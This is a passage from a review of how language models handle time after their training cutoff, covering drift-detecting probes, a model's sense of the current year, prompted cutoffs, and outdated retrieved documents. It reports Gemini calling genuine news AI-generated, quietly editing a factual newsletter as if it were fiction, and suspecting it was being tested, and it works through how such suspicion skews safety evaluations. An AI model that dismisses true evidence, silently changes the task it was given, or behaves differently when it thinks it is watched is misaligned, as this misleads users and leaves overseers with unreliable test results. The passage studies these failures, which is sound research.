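They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted question scores higher than a randomly chosen one that has not drifted. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.93. Methods that use a model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or internal signs of correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.56, partly because outdated answers are often confident. Of the stale-recall answers, 31% were more confident than the median stable-correct answer.

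Most questions about drifted facts concern years after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by treating any late year in the question as a sign of drift. When the researchers included all years, the AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98. The lower figures come from a stricter test, in which they trained and evaluated the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff.

The shortcut could still partly work even there, because a post is more likely to have a new holder four years after the cutoff than one year after. But in another test, the researchers removed words about time from the questions and the average AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.881, so the year explains little of the result.

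The probe also responds to more than the name of a former coach or minister. On all six models, it gave clearly higher scores to stale-recall answers than to anachronisms. Both kinds of answer name former holders, but only stale-recall answers concern facts that have changed since the cutoff.

### What the probe may have learned

Strictly speaking, a model cannot know that its answer is out of date if the change came after its last training text. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama 2 named Tom Wolf, whom Josh Shapiro had replaced in January 2023. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, so its internal activity could at most contain a prediction of this change. The probe, by contrast, learned from labels that the researchers made with data from 2026.

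A simpler possibility is that the probe has learned which kinds of fact change often. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a formula that needs no access to the model. If a post changed hands ρ times a year before the cutoff, and the question concerns a time t years after it, the formula estimates the probability of a change as

s = 1 − e^(−ρt).

For a club that changed its coach five times in ten years, ρ is 0.5, so the estimate after two years is 63%. For a company that changed owners once in ten years, the two-year estimate is 18%. This formula did better than all the confidence-based methods but worse than the probe.

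| Questions | Formula (AUROC) | Drift probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Post had changed hands before the cutoff (92% of questions) | 0.709 | 0.905 |
| Post had never changed hands before (8%) | 0.500 | 0.777 |
| Coaches only, with earlier changes | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Company owners only, with earlier changes | 0.652 | 0.808 |

The rows for coaches and owners are important because each compares facts of the same kind. A probe that had learned only that coaches change more often than owners would score 0.5 in each row.

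The researchers also extended the data to 18 kinds of fact, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the remaining one. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when training included all 18. The probe had therefore learned something that also applies to kinds of fact it wasn't trained on.

Elbadry and colleagues give another argument that the signal depends on the particular model. They put identical questions to two models, choosing facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the largest comparison used 985 questions, more than twice as many as the researchers had held out for testing either probe. Unless they retrained the probes for this comparison, most of those questions concerned facts from the training set, which were already labeled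 "changed" for one model and "unchanged" for the other.

Recognising types of fact therefore doesn't explain the probe's success, and past rates of change explain only part of it. But a model may have learned much better evidence of a coming change than the formula uses. Pennsylvania's constitution bars governors from a third consecutive term, and by September 2022 the press was reporting widely on the election to replace Wolf. A coach's poor results or an owner's debts can also make a change likely. The probe may be detecting forecasts based on this sort of evidence.

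The model's accuracy was highest (0.945) for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large public corpus, and lowest (0.782) for the quarter with the fewest. This fits the idea that the model is forecasting, since predicting a post's future requires information about the post.

A direct test would separate scheduled changes, such as the end of a final term, from surprises, such as a sudden death. If the probe picks up expectations, it should do much worse on the surprises. If it does well on both, that would suggest the model had been trained on text from after its stated cutoff.

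It is also unclear whether the signal affects what a model says. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the average difference in internal activity between outdated and correct answers. This changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of answers from two other models. But that difference is almost unrelated to what the drift probe reads, so the experiment does not settle whether the drift signal affects answers.

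### Checking one answer in five

The probe can be useful even if it only detects forecasts. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that can check only 20% of a model's answers. They ranked the questions by different scores, looked up the top 20% in Wikidata and kept the model's answers to the rest.

| How the system chooses what to check | Drifted facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 24% |
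| Probe trained to detect correct answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Formula based on past changes | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 questions concern drifted facts, 200 lookups would catch 63 of those questions with the probe and 49 with the formula. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the probe and 71.7% with random checks. A real system would gain less, because every lookup in the simulation returned the correct answer. When an assistant should check also depends on how much a mistake would harm the user.

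The formula needs only public records, so anyone can apply it to a closed model. The probe requires access to the model's internal activity and labelled examples of facts that have changed. On posts that had never changed hands before the cutoff, the probe also loses most of its lead, catching 48% of the drifted facts compared with 44% for uncertainty about the first token.

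## What year a model takes it to be

A language model can name the right year when asked and still write about that year as if it were in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore measured two notions of the present separately. The **associative current year** is the year at which a model's verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. The **declarative current year** is the year the model names when asked what year it is. The two usually agree in a finished assistant, but they come from different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

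### The year at which the verbs change

To find the associative year, the researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. They did the same for every other year in a range and compared two sums:

p(past) = p(was) + p(were),

p(present or future) = p(is) + p(are) + p(will).

The associative year is the first year for which the second sum is larger. Present and future share a sum because English often uses the same verb for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Averaged over the years 1950 to 2050, the five words received more than 90% of the probability in each of 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only.

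On average, the associative year of these models was about ten months (0.85 years) away from the training cutoff. Four models matched the cutoff year exactly. Eight were one or two years early, as one would expect if training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, and only OLMo2-7B was late. When the prompt also named a month, the average error fell to nine months. More than half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, which did not switch tense until January 2029. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

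All 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, so someone who guessed 2023 every time would be off by only 1.15 years on average. The method's separation of the two groups is better evidence for it. It gave 2019 or 2020 for the five older models and 2021 to 2024 for the other eight.

The result also does not depend on those three words. Six other openings gave a similar switch, including the odd "In the magic show in 2020, there magically". A further test used sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2020". In both tenses, the probability of the whole sentence rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply there.

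### The year a model states

To measure the declarative year, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, took the most probable year after each and averaged the results. They gave assistants questions and instructions, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and gave base models sentences to complete, such as "Today, the year is". The table covers OLMo2-1B at different stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers.

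| OLMo2-1B after | Associative year | Declarative year | Spread across prompts | Probability of the stated year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 2021 | 2015 | ±2.3 years | 4% |
| Second stage of pretraining | 2023 | 2011 | ±15 years | 6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | within a year of 2023 | 2023 | none | 60% |

Pretraining thus gave the model a fairly accurate associative year but no stable declarative one. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave 2023 for every prompt, which was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples. Later training steps hardly changed this answer.

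Fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the model to answer questions or by showing it the year 2023 many times. To test these explanations separately, the researchers fine-tuned new copies of OLMo2-1B on altered data. For one copy, they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. This copy consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%, whereas a control copy trained on the full data answered 2023, with a probability of 48%. For eight more copies, they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. In all eight, the declarative year moved by the same amount, to within a year. Practice in answering therefore seems to make the answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

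A developer who reuses old example conversations may therefore give a new model an old declarative year. A similar effect could explain why models often state a cutoff earlier than their real one. For example, when Pęzik and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus for its cutoff, it answered 2021, but Anthropic gives the date as August 2023.

### Swapping one number inside the model

A model passes each token through a series of layers. At every layer, a list of numbers represents what the model has computed for that token so far. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for a single direction in this list that determines the tense. Suppose h₁ is the list for the year in "In 1850, there", h₂ is the list for the year in "In 3100, there", and w is a direction of length 1. The experiment replaces h₁ with

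h₁′ = h₁ + [(w · h₂) − (w · h₁)] w.

This gives the 1850 prompt the 3100 prompt's value along w and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. If w encodes the difference between past and future, the model should now give "will" or "is" a higher probability than "was".

The researchers fitted w on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years between 1000 and 4000 and tested it on 1,024 other pairs. In OLMo2-7B, they found a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22, that controlled the tense. A random direction produced the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway.

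The swap also worked with numbers that were not dates. For example, when the second value came from a sum containing 1789, the tense changed as intended more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but much less often in later ones. This suggests that the early layers respond to any number that looks like a year, while the later ones respond more specifically to dates.

In a second kind of test, called a knockout, the researchers set to zero what five neighbouring layers add at one token. For the tense task, knockouts had the largest effect in the early layers at the year and in the later layers at the end of the prompt. The model appears to look up a tense for the year, much as it looks up a capital for a country, and then use it to choose the verb.

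Knockouts showed no comparable route for the declarative year. The tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording, for instance between "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models direct a lot of attention to the first token of any text. The tests tracked only the first three digits of the answer, so a change from 2021 to 2023 would not have registered. The results make a shared mechanism unlikely but don't rule it out.

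### Attempts to move both years

In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues used the system prompt to tell versions of OLMo2-1B that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. A version that had seen a system prompt with the year 2023 throughout its fine-tuning stated the year it was given 94.6% of the time, with an average error of under half a year. A version with ordinary fine-tuning did so 50.7% of the time, with an average error of almost seven years.

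The associative year matched the target in 1.7% of cases for the first version and 1.4% for the second. It was always a year from 2019 to 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 targets.

The researchers compared this with two methods that change a model's parameters, the fine-tuning on shifted years and weight editing. Weight editing calculates a small change to selected parameters so that the model gives a new response to certain prompts. The table shows the results for eight target years.

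| Target year | Associative year after a system prompt | Associative year after shifted fine-tuning | Associative year after an edit to verb tense | Declarative year after the same edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 | 2023 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 | 2023 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 | 2023 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 | 2022 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2023 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 | 2023 |
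| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 | 2023 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 | 2022 |

Shifted fine-tuning matched the associative year exactly in one model of the eight. It came close for 2041 and fairly close for 2058, but those two results are worse than they look. The researchers also scored the tense in every year y from 1900 to 2250, using

C = −(1/351) · Σ log p(correct tense in year y),

where the past tense is correct before the target year and the present or future from then on. A model that gave both tenses 50% in every year would score log 2, or about 0.69, and lower is better. The models for 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52. Their first switch of tense was near the target, but they must have strongly preferred the wrong tense in many other years.

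Editing the link between years and tenses worked much better, with C at 0.10 or below for all eight targets, but the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. A separate edit to the sentence "The current year is" moved the declarative year to the target every time but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. An obvious next experiment is to make both edits in one model.

System prompts had more effect on some newer and larger models.

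| Model | Declarative year matches the target | Associative year matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

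OLMo2-1B failed almost completely, but not all models did. Qwen3.5 27B matched both years for more than half of the targets, and in two small models the associative year followed the prompt more often than the declarative year did. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 4B and 9B Qwen models did far worse on tense than the 2B model. The scores count only exact matches, so a model that was always one year off would get the same 0% as a model whose year never changed.

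Most of these target years, such as 1905 and 2223, are also far from what users need, because the deployment gap is typically a year or two. When the prompt gave 2029, six years after OLMo2-1B's cutoff, the associative year did move to 2029. That is a single case, but it suggests that moving the tense forward by a few years may be much easier than the overall success rate implies.

### From verb tense to ordinary answers

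An old associative year could cause visible mistakes. An assistant whose system prompt gives the date as December 2026 might still write that the World Cup "will take place" in the summer of 2026. But the choice of one verb after a three-word prompt is a narrow measure, and it doesn't predict how current a model's facts are. The OLMo2 models that switched tense close to their cutoff mostly named outdated officeholders. In Llama 2, a year in the prompt moved many answers towards that year, although the same kind of prompt barely affected tense in OLMo2-1B. A more informative test would edit a model's associative year and check whether the model then names different officeholders or describes different events as finished.

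Stating the date in the prompt does work when a model needs it only for a calculation. *Temporal Understanding Under Deictic Frame of Reference* (Zhang and Rayz, 2025) gave four models short histories with the names replaced by placeholders. It told them that the current year was, say, 1905, and asked them to rate how close an event was to the present, from 0 to 1. The ratings peaked at the stated date and fell over the 50 years on either side. Beyond that, some models gave erratic ratings. The prompt contained both the current date and the event's date, so the models could answer by comparing two numbers, without recalling anything about the period.

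The date in a system prompt can even change answers that have nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic, programming and following instructions. They varied only the date, between 2024 and 2026, and made sure that repeated runs with the same date gave identical output. Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Overall scores moved by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled each other out.

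Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. The effect therefore looks more like general sensitivity to small changes than reasoning about the date. It still matters to anyone who measures temporal drift, because the change of date alone can make two runs on different days give different results. None of the 11 widely used evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixed the date by default.

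A third way to estimate a model's present gives quite different years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. People tell nearby things apart more finely than distant ones, so the researchers looked for the point where each model rated neighbouring years least alike. That point was 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, but 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data runs to December 2023. The researchers warn that other properties of the numbers also affect these estimates. It would be risky to treat any one of the three measures as the year a model takes it to be.

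### Telling a model to forget recent years

The forecasting tests on past events used prompted cutoffs, which are instructions to answer as if a model's knowledge ended on an earlier date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with three kinds of question.

- **Facts that changed.** Asked who the US president is with a cutoff in 2022, a model should name Joe Biden. The prompts succeeded about 82.5% of the time.
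- **Words that changed.** With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. Success was about 70%, but the test was lenient. It counted any shift of the model's definition towards the older meaning, and random rewording would pass such a test about half the time.
- **Consequences of later events.** With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, as planned. A model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question does not mention. Success was only about 19.2%.

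The last kind of question asks for an old forecast, but the models mostly gave the known outcome instead. Gao and colleagues suggest that missing dates in the training data may be one reason for the failures, but they did not test this.

Models trained for reasoning did much better on these questions. Depending on the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70% to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48% to 53%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded 12% to 20% of the time. Yet in the Metaculus experiment by Li and colleagues, reasoning models used more of their later knowledge in their forecasts than other models did. This may be because a reasoning model can work out that the Olympics take place every four years and pick 2020 from the options, whereas a forecast rarely follows from such a simple rule.

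Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can make a prompted cutoff less effective. In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's success on consequence questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the reasoning brings up the events the model is supposed to ignore. Having the model first restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before that date raised success to 66.4%.

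The starting figure of 50.5% is far above the 14% to 20% that Gao and colleagues found for the same model. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. If a model already gives the older answer, a prompt cannot change its answer to that one, and Gao and colleagues would have counted this as a failure.

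Asai and colleagues also took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, set a cutoff zero to nine years before each event, and asked the model whether the event had ever occurred. With the basic instruction, the model gave the required "no" 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With the two extra steps, the success rate was around 90% for every cutoff. But "no" was the right answer to every question with a cutoff, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Adding events from before the cutoff would show whether the model rejected only the events it was supposed to.

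### Steering towards a period

Adding to a model's internal activity, the method that made Llama 2 name a later prime minister of Japan, is called steering. An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, used it to move models towards the Old, Middle and Early Modern periods of English and Chinese. In the basic version, they had a model do the same tasks in the role of someone from an earlier period and of someone from today. The difference between its average activity in the two roles gives a direction v. While the model writes, the software changes the activity h at a layer to

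h′ = h + λ · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ is between 0.05 and 0.15, so the push is 5% to 15% of the activity's own size.

A model steered towards Early Modern English answered a question about how to live a good life with "thou shalt" and advice about virtue. Steering changed its style more reliably than its knowledge. An and colleagues checked the people, things and ideas that the steered models mentioned. Even with the best variant of the method for each model, 19% to 30% of these came from after the target period, and the rates varied widely between answers.

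Style and knowledge were hard to separate. The researchers removed the part of v that corresponds to archaic wording and steered with the rest. This worked at least as well as before for the Middle and Early Modern periods, but for the Old period the model showed more knowledge from later times. The model's representation of a distant period may depend partly on how people wrote then. Writing style would help little in telling 2024 from 2026, because the language has hardly changed.

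The periods in this experiment are also centuries long, and the researchers warn that their method can smooth over sudden changes. The Japanese example shows that steering towards a single year can work for facts. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) describes vectors that change the tense or aspect of a model's sentences, usually with a small loss of quality, although a Qwen model's text degraded severely in one test of free writing. It is still an open question whether a single vector can change the facts, the verb tense and the stated year together.

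## How models handle documents newer or older than their knowledge

Putting a date in the prompt often changes the year a model names but little else. To give a model newer facts, developers rely mostly on documents that users paste in or a search tool fetches. But a model may dismiss a true report because it is newer than its training data, or drop a correct answer because an outdated document contradicts it.

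### True news taken for fiction

The best-known case of a model rejecting the current date comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a long review of the model, includes Karpathy's own account. Gemini denied that the year was 2025 and suggested that Karpathy was tricking it. When he showed it articles, Wikipedia entries and image-search results, it called them AI-generated and cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof. Karpathy eventually noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With the tool on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date.

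Karpathy suspected that Google had supplied an early version with an outdated system prompt, so this case alone is weak evidence about the released product. But the same review quotes Alice Blair, who writes an AI newsletter and had the same problem with a correct system prompt, which gave the date as 18 November 2025. Gemini's written reasoning placed that date in the future and treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as imaginary.

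Gemini 3 Pro still reasoned this way in February 2026, even with search on. One user published excerpts from its reasoning. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the search results behind that answer as "alternate reality or satire" because they carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term. On another question, the prompt gave the current time as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning treated this as a further sign that the model was being tested.

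The problem is older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from about April 2025, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. When questioned, it apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. The next month, according to Futurism, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) told people who asked about the year that it was not 2025. Google soon corrected the answer without explaining the cause, and a spokesperson said the company uses such examples to update its systems.

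Google does not seem to have commented on Karpathy's test, and no one seems to have tested systematically whether models from late 2026 still behave this way. One hint that the problem outlasted 2025 comes from a template for developers who use Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*. The template includes the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." An older copy has 2025 instead, so the reminder also goes stale unless software fills in the year.

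### Why more evidence did not help

A model's disbelief of newer documents begins with an assumed current date that is too early. Google's *Panduan Developer Gemini 3* lists a January 2025 cutoff for several Gemini 3 models, and training data from the last months before a cutoff is sparse, so 2024 is a natural guess for the current year. If the year were 2024, an article about events in 2026 could not be an ordinary news report.

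That inference is sound within a training corpus, where any passage about events after the cutoff must be a forecast, a plan, fiction or a mistake, because nobody could have reported on them yet. It fails once people use the model, because every conversation then takes place after the cutoff and most documents about later events are genuine.

Bayes' rule shows why adding more articles may change nothing. Call the documents "real" if time has simply passed and "staged" if someone has invented them for a test or a joke. Then

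odds of real after reading = odds of real before reading × P(documents | real) / P(documents | staged).

A model might start with odds of 1 to 99 that the year is really 2025. If each article it reads is ten times as likely to appear in a real 2025 as in a clumsy hoax, three independent articles raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91%. But a thorough test would contain exactly the articles that a real 2025 would, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 99 however many articles the model read.

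Karpathy's evidence may have failed for this reason. Search results may have convinced the model because they are harder for a user to forge. But anyone who controls the model's tools can forge those too, and in February the model described real search results as simulated. A more dependable remedy is to train the model to expect from the start that people will use it long after its cutoff.

Explanations for why Gemini's odds started so low are speculative. Blair suspects that Google trained it too heavily on evaluations, so it learned to treat any input as a test. Other users blame training against prompt injection, in which strangers hide instructions in a document to take control of a model. Such training rewards a model for distrusting strange input, so it may also distrust a year of unfamiliar news.

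### What the suspicion costs

The user who published the February excerpts found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after writing a long, elaborate hypothetical, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

Other problems are harder to see. When Blair asked Gemini to edit a non-fiction newsletter, it treated the text as fiction and returned its suggestions without saying so. In its reasoning, Gemini listed its aims as flow, clarity and internal consistency. Someone who edits a story has no reason to check it against the facts, so errors in the newsletter could have passed unnoticed. In February, when asked about the most surprising events of 2026, the model considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as news. A model that acted on this idea would present predictions as things that had happened.

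Suspicion can also distort safety tests, which are meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves safely at a rate g when it suspects a test and at a rate b when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share s₁ of actual tests and a share s₂ of ordinary conversations, the test result differs from the true rate by

(s₁ − s₂) × (g − b).

During a casual programming task, Gemini gave Blair estimates between 10% and 65% that it was being evaluated. If a model suspected an evaluation 65% of the time in tests and 10% of the time in use, and behaved safely 99% of the time when suspicious and 90% otherwise (both invented figures), a test would overstate its safety by about five percentage points. Late dates would add no error if they raised suspicion equally in tests and in use. But they probably raise it more in use, because developers test a model before release,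 soon after its training data ends, while users keep bringing newer documents for a year or more. The error can also go the other way, because a model that takes real people for fictional ones may be less careful with them.

### When an old document replaces a correct answer

A developer can instruct a model to rely on the text it is given. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. For hypothetical scenarios, the guide advises telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth. The same instruction might help a model accept surprising news, but it also removes the model's defence against outdated documents.

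In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how much damage stale documents do. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

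The researchers first asked each question without any document. They then added the outdated advice and calculated the share of correct answers that became wrong. The table shows this share for two small models on medical questions, with four versions of the prompt.

| What comes with the outdated advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Only its year | 30% | 36% |
| Its year and the label "most current" | 34% | 60% |
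| The same label and a request to consider the document | 45% | 68% |
| The same label and an order to follow the document over prior knowledge | 66% | 76% |

The top row is closest to an ordinary search. In the other rows the label is false, so they partly measure whether a model believes a misleading prompt. Each column is based on about 50 questions, and each "document" was a single sentence. A full web page would give a model more clues about the page's age, but also more text supporting the old advice.

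With the strongest prompt, the share ranged from 17% on software to 91% on medicine, both for Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. If it was also told to follow the document, that figure reflects instruction-following as much as misplaced trust.

When given documents with the new advice instead of the old, the Llama and Qwen models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. So the models' readiness to follow documents makes retrieval useful but also makes outdated documents harmful.

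Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many of the retrieved documents are outdated. Let a be the share of questions the model gets right from memory, P the share of those answers that an outdated document spoils, and q the share of outdated documents. If a current document always produces the right answer, and an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer, accuracy with retrieval is

(1 − q) + q · a · (1 − P).

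This is higher than a as long as

q < (1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − P)).

Qwen2.5 7B answered 61% of the medical questions correctly from memory. With P at 37%, retrieval improves its accuracy as long as fewer than 63% of the documents are outdated. For a model that answers 95% correctly from memory and has a P of 89%, close to GPT-5.5's results, the limit is about 6%. When a model already knows most of the answers, documents can correct only a few mistakes, while outdated ones can cause many.

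### Publication dates and periods of validity

The models in the top row of the table already had the document's year, so showing a model a date does not seem to be a reliable defence. Ahmed and colleagues tested this more closely on 50 changes whose exact timing was clear from official sources. They showed four models the same old document twice, first with a question date before the change and then with one after it. A model that used the dates well would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second. The table gives the drop in old answers from the first date to the second, in percentage points.

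| Model | Dates only | A sentence on when the advice stopped applying | The same information in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The figures for dates alone are low partly because the prompt did not indicate that the guideline was no longer in force. A guideline from 2015 may still apply in 2026, so a model could switch only if it remembered the change or guessed from the document's age. Once the prompt states when the advice stopped applying, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models do well. In the two large models, the researchers traced the effect to components that also compare ordinary numbers.

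Asking a model to judge whether a document is current before using it is not a reliable fix. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B mostly answered that it was uncertain. Sometimes a model flagged a document as superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

Another option is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Most retrieval software turns the question and each document into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this method with a policy whose deadline changes from 30 to 60 days. The two versions are so alike that both match the question almost equally well. The VersionRAG system instead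 records which document is a version of which and searches using those links. The paper reports that VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, ranking documents by both relevance and recency. In tests with sets of one current and two outdated documents, this lowered the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Preferring recent pages may also favor a careless new blog post over an older, accurate page about a law unchanged since 1990. The tests could not show this problem because every set included a newer document that was correct.

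### Weighing a document against memory

When a document and a model's memory disagree, a system can compare them at the later of two dates, the document's writing date and the model's effective cutoff for the subject. Let D be the probability that the document's claim was true on that later date, and M the same probability for the remembered answer. If the two sources make their mistakes independently, the odds that the document has the right answer rather than the memory are

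[D / (1 − D)] ÷ [M / (1 − M)].

The faster facts change, the less likely the older source is to still be right. Under the formula that Elbadry and colleagues based on past changes, a claim that was true g years before the date of the newer source has a probability of e^(−ρg) of still being true at that date, where ρ is the rate of change. The table assumes that a document is right 95% of the time when written and that the model's memory is right 90% of the time at the cutoff.

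| Fact | Document two years newer than the cutoff | Document two years older than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Football coach, a change every 2 years (ρ = 0.5) | 97% for the document | 6% for the document |
| Long-lived law, a change every 50 years (ρ = 0.02) | 75% | 54% |

For the coach, the choice between the two sources depends almost entirely on their dates. For the law, dates matter much less, and a system should give more weight to who wrote the document. Today's date doesn't affect this comparison, because a change after both sources were written would make both wrong, but it helps a system decide whether to look further. A six-month-old page about the coach still has a 22% chance of being outdated, since 1 − e^(−0.25) = 0.22.

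It is optimistic to assume that errors in a model's memory are independent of errors in the pages it retrieves. Models learn from the same web that search tools draw on, so an old page and an old memory can agree because the model learned from that page. In that case, their agreement is not evidence that the answer is current.

### An undated page with an old forecast

Someone might ask in December 2026 whether a city's new tram line is open, and the search tool might return only one page, which has no visible date and says "The line will open next spring." The page's crawl date is October 2026, and it mentions a mayor who took office in January 2023.

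These clues place the writing date between January 2023 and October 2026, so "next spring" could be the spring of 2024, 2025, 2026 or 2027. If all four are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the planned opening date has passed. If 60% of such tram lines are open once their planned date has passed, the chance that this one is open is 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, so neither a flat yes nor a flat no would be a good answer.

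Dating the page more precisely helps less than one might expect. If the system learned that the page was from the summer of 2024, the chance would rise only to 60%. A search for a timetable is more useful, because a working tram line has one. If such a search succeeds 95% of the time for an open line and never for an unopened one, finding nothing lowers the chance from 45% to

(0.45 × 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55) = 4%.

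A good answer would then be that an undated page announced an opening for the following spring, but there is no sign that the line is running. If the software mistakenly gives the model the crawl year as the page's date, "next spring" will seem to mean spring 2027, and the model will probably answer that the line will open in a few months.

### How far web search solves the problem

There is a good case that search has solved most of this. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, models given a current document nearly always gave a current answer. Search also ended Karpathy's argument with Gemini, and even the confused reasoning of February 2026 mostly led to correct answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically.

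In the same test, AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, so web access alone does not ensure good answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Several models gave misinformation both times, which shows that putting a correction online does not ensure that models will use it. Neither test was about outdated facts, but Guan and colleagues studied outdated advice in medical guidelines and found that search tools could lower GPT-5's accuracy as well as raise it.

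Search also helps only when a model uses it. Google gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a cutoff of January 2025 and refers developers to its search tool for anything newer. The company's guide says that higher "thinking levels", which let the model reason for longer, encourage it to use more tools to explore and verify. The guide recommends lower levels or a fixed limit on tool calls to developers who want fewer calls. The lowest level is meant for uses such as quick factual answers, but some of those answers change, such as the name of a minister or the price of a product.

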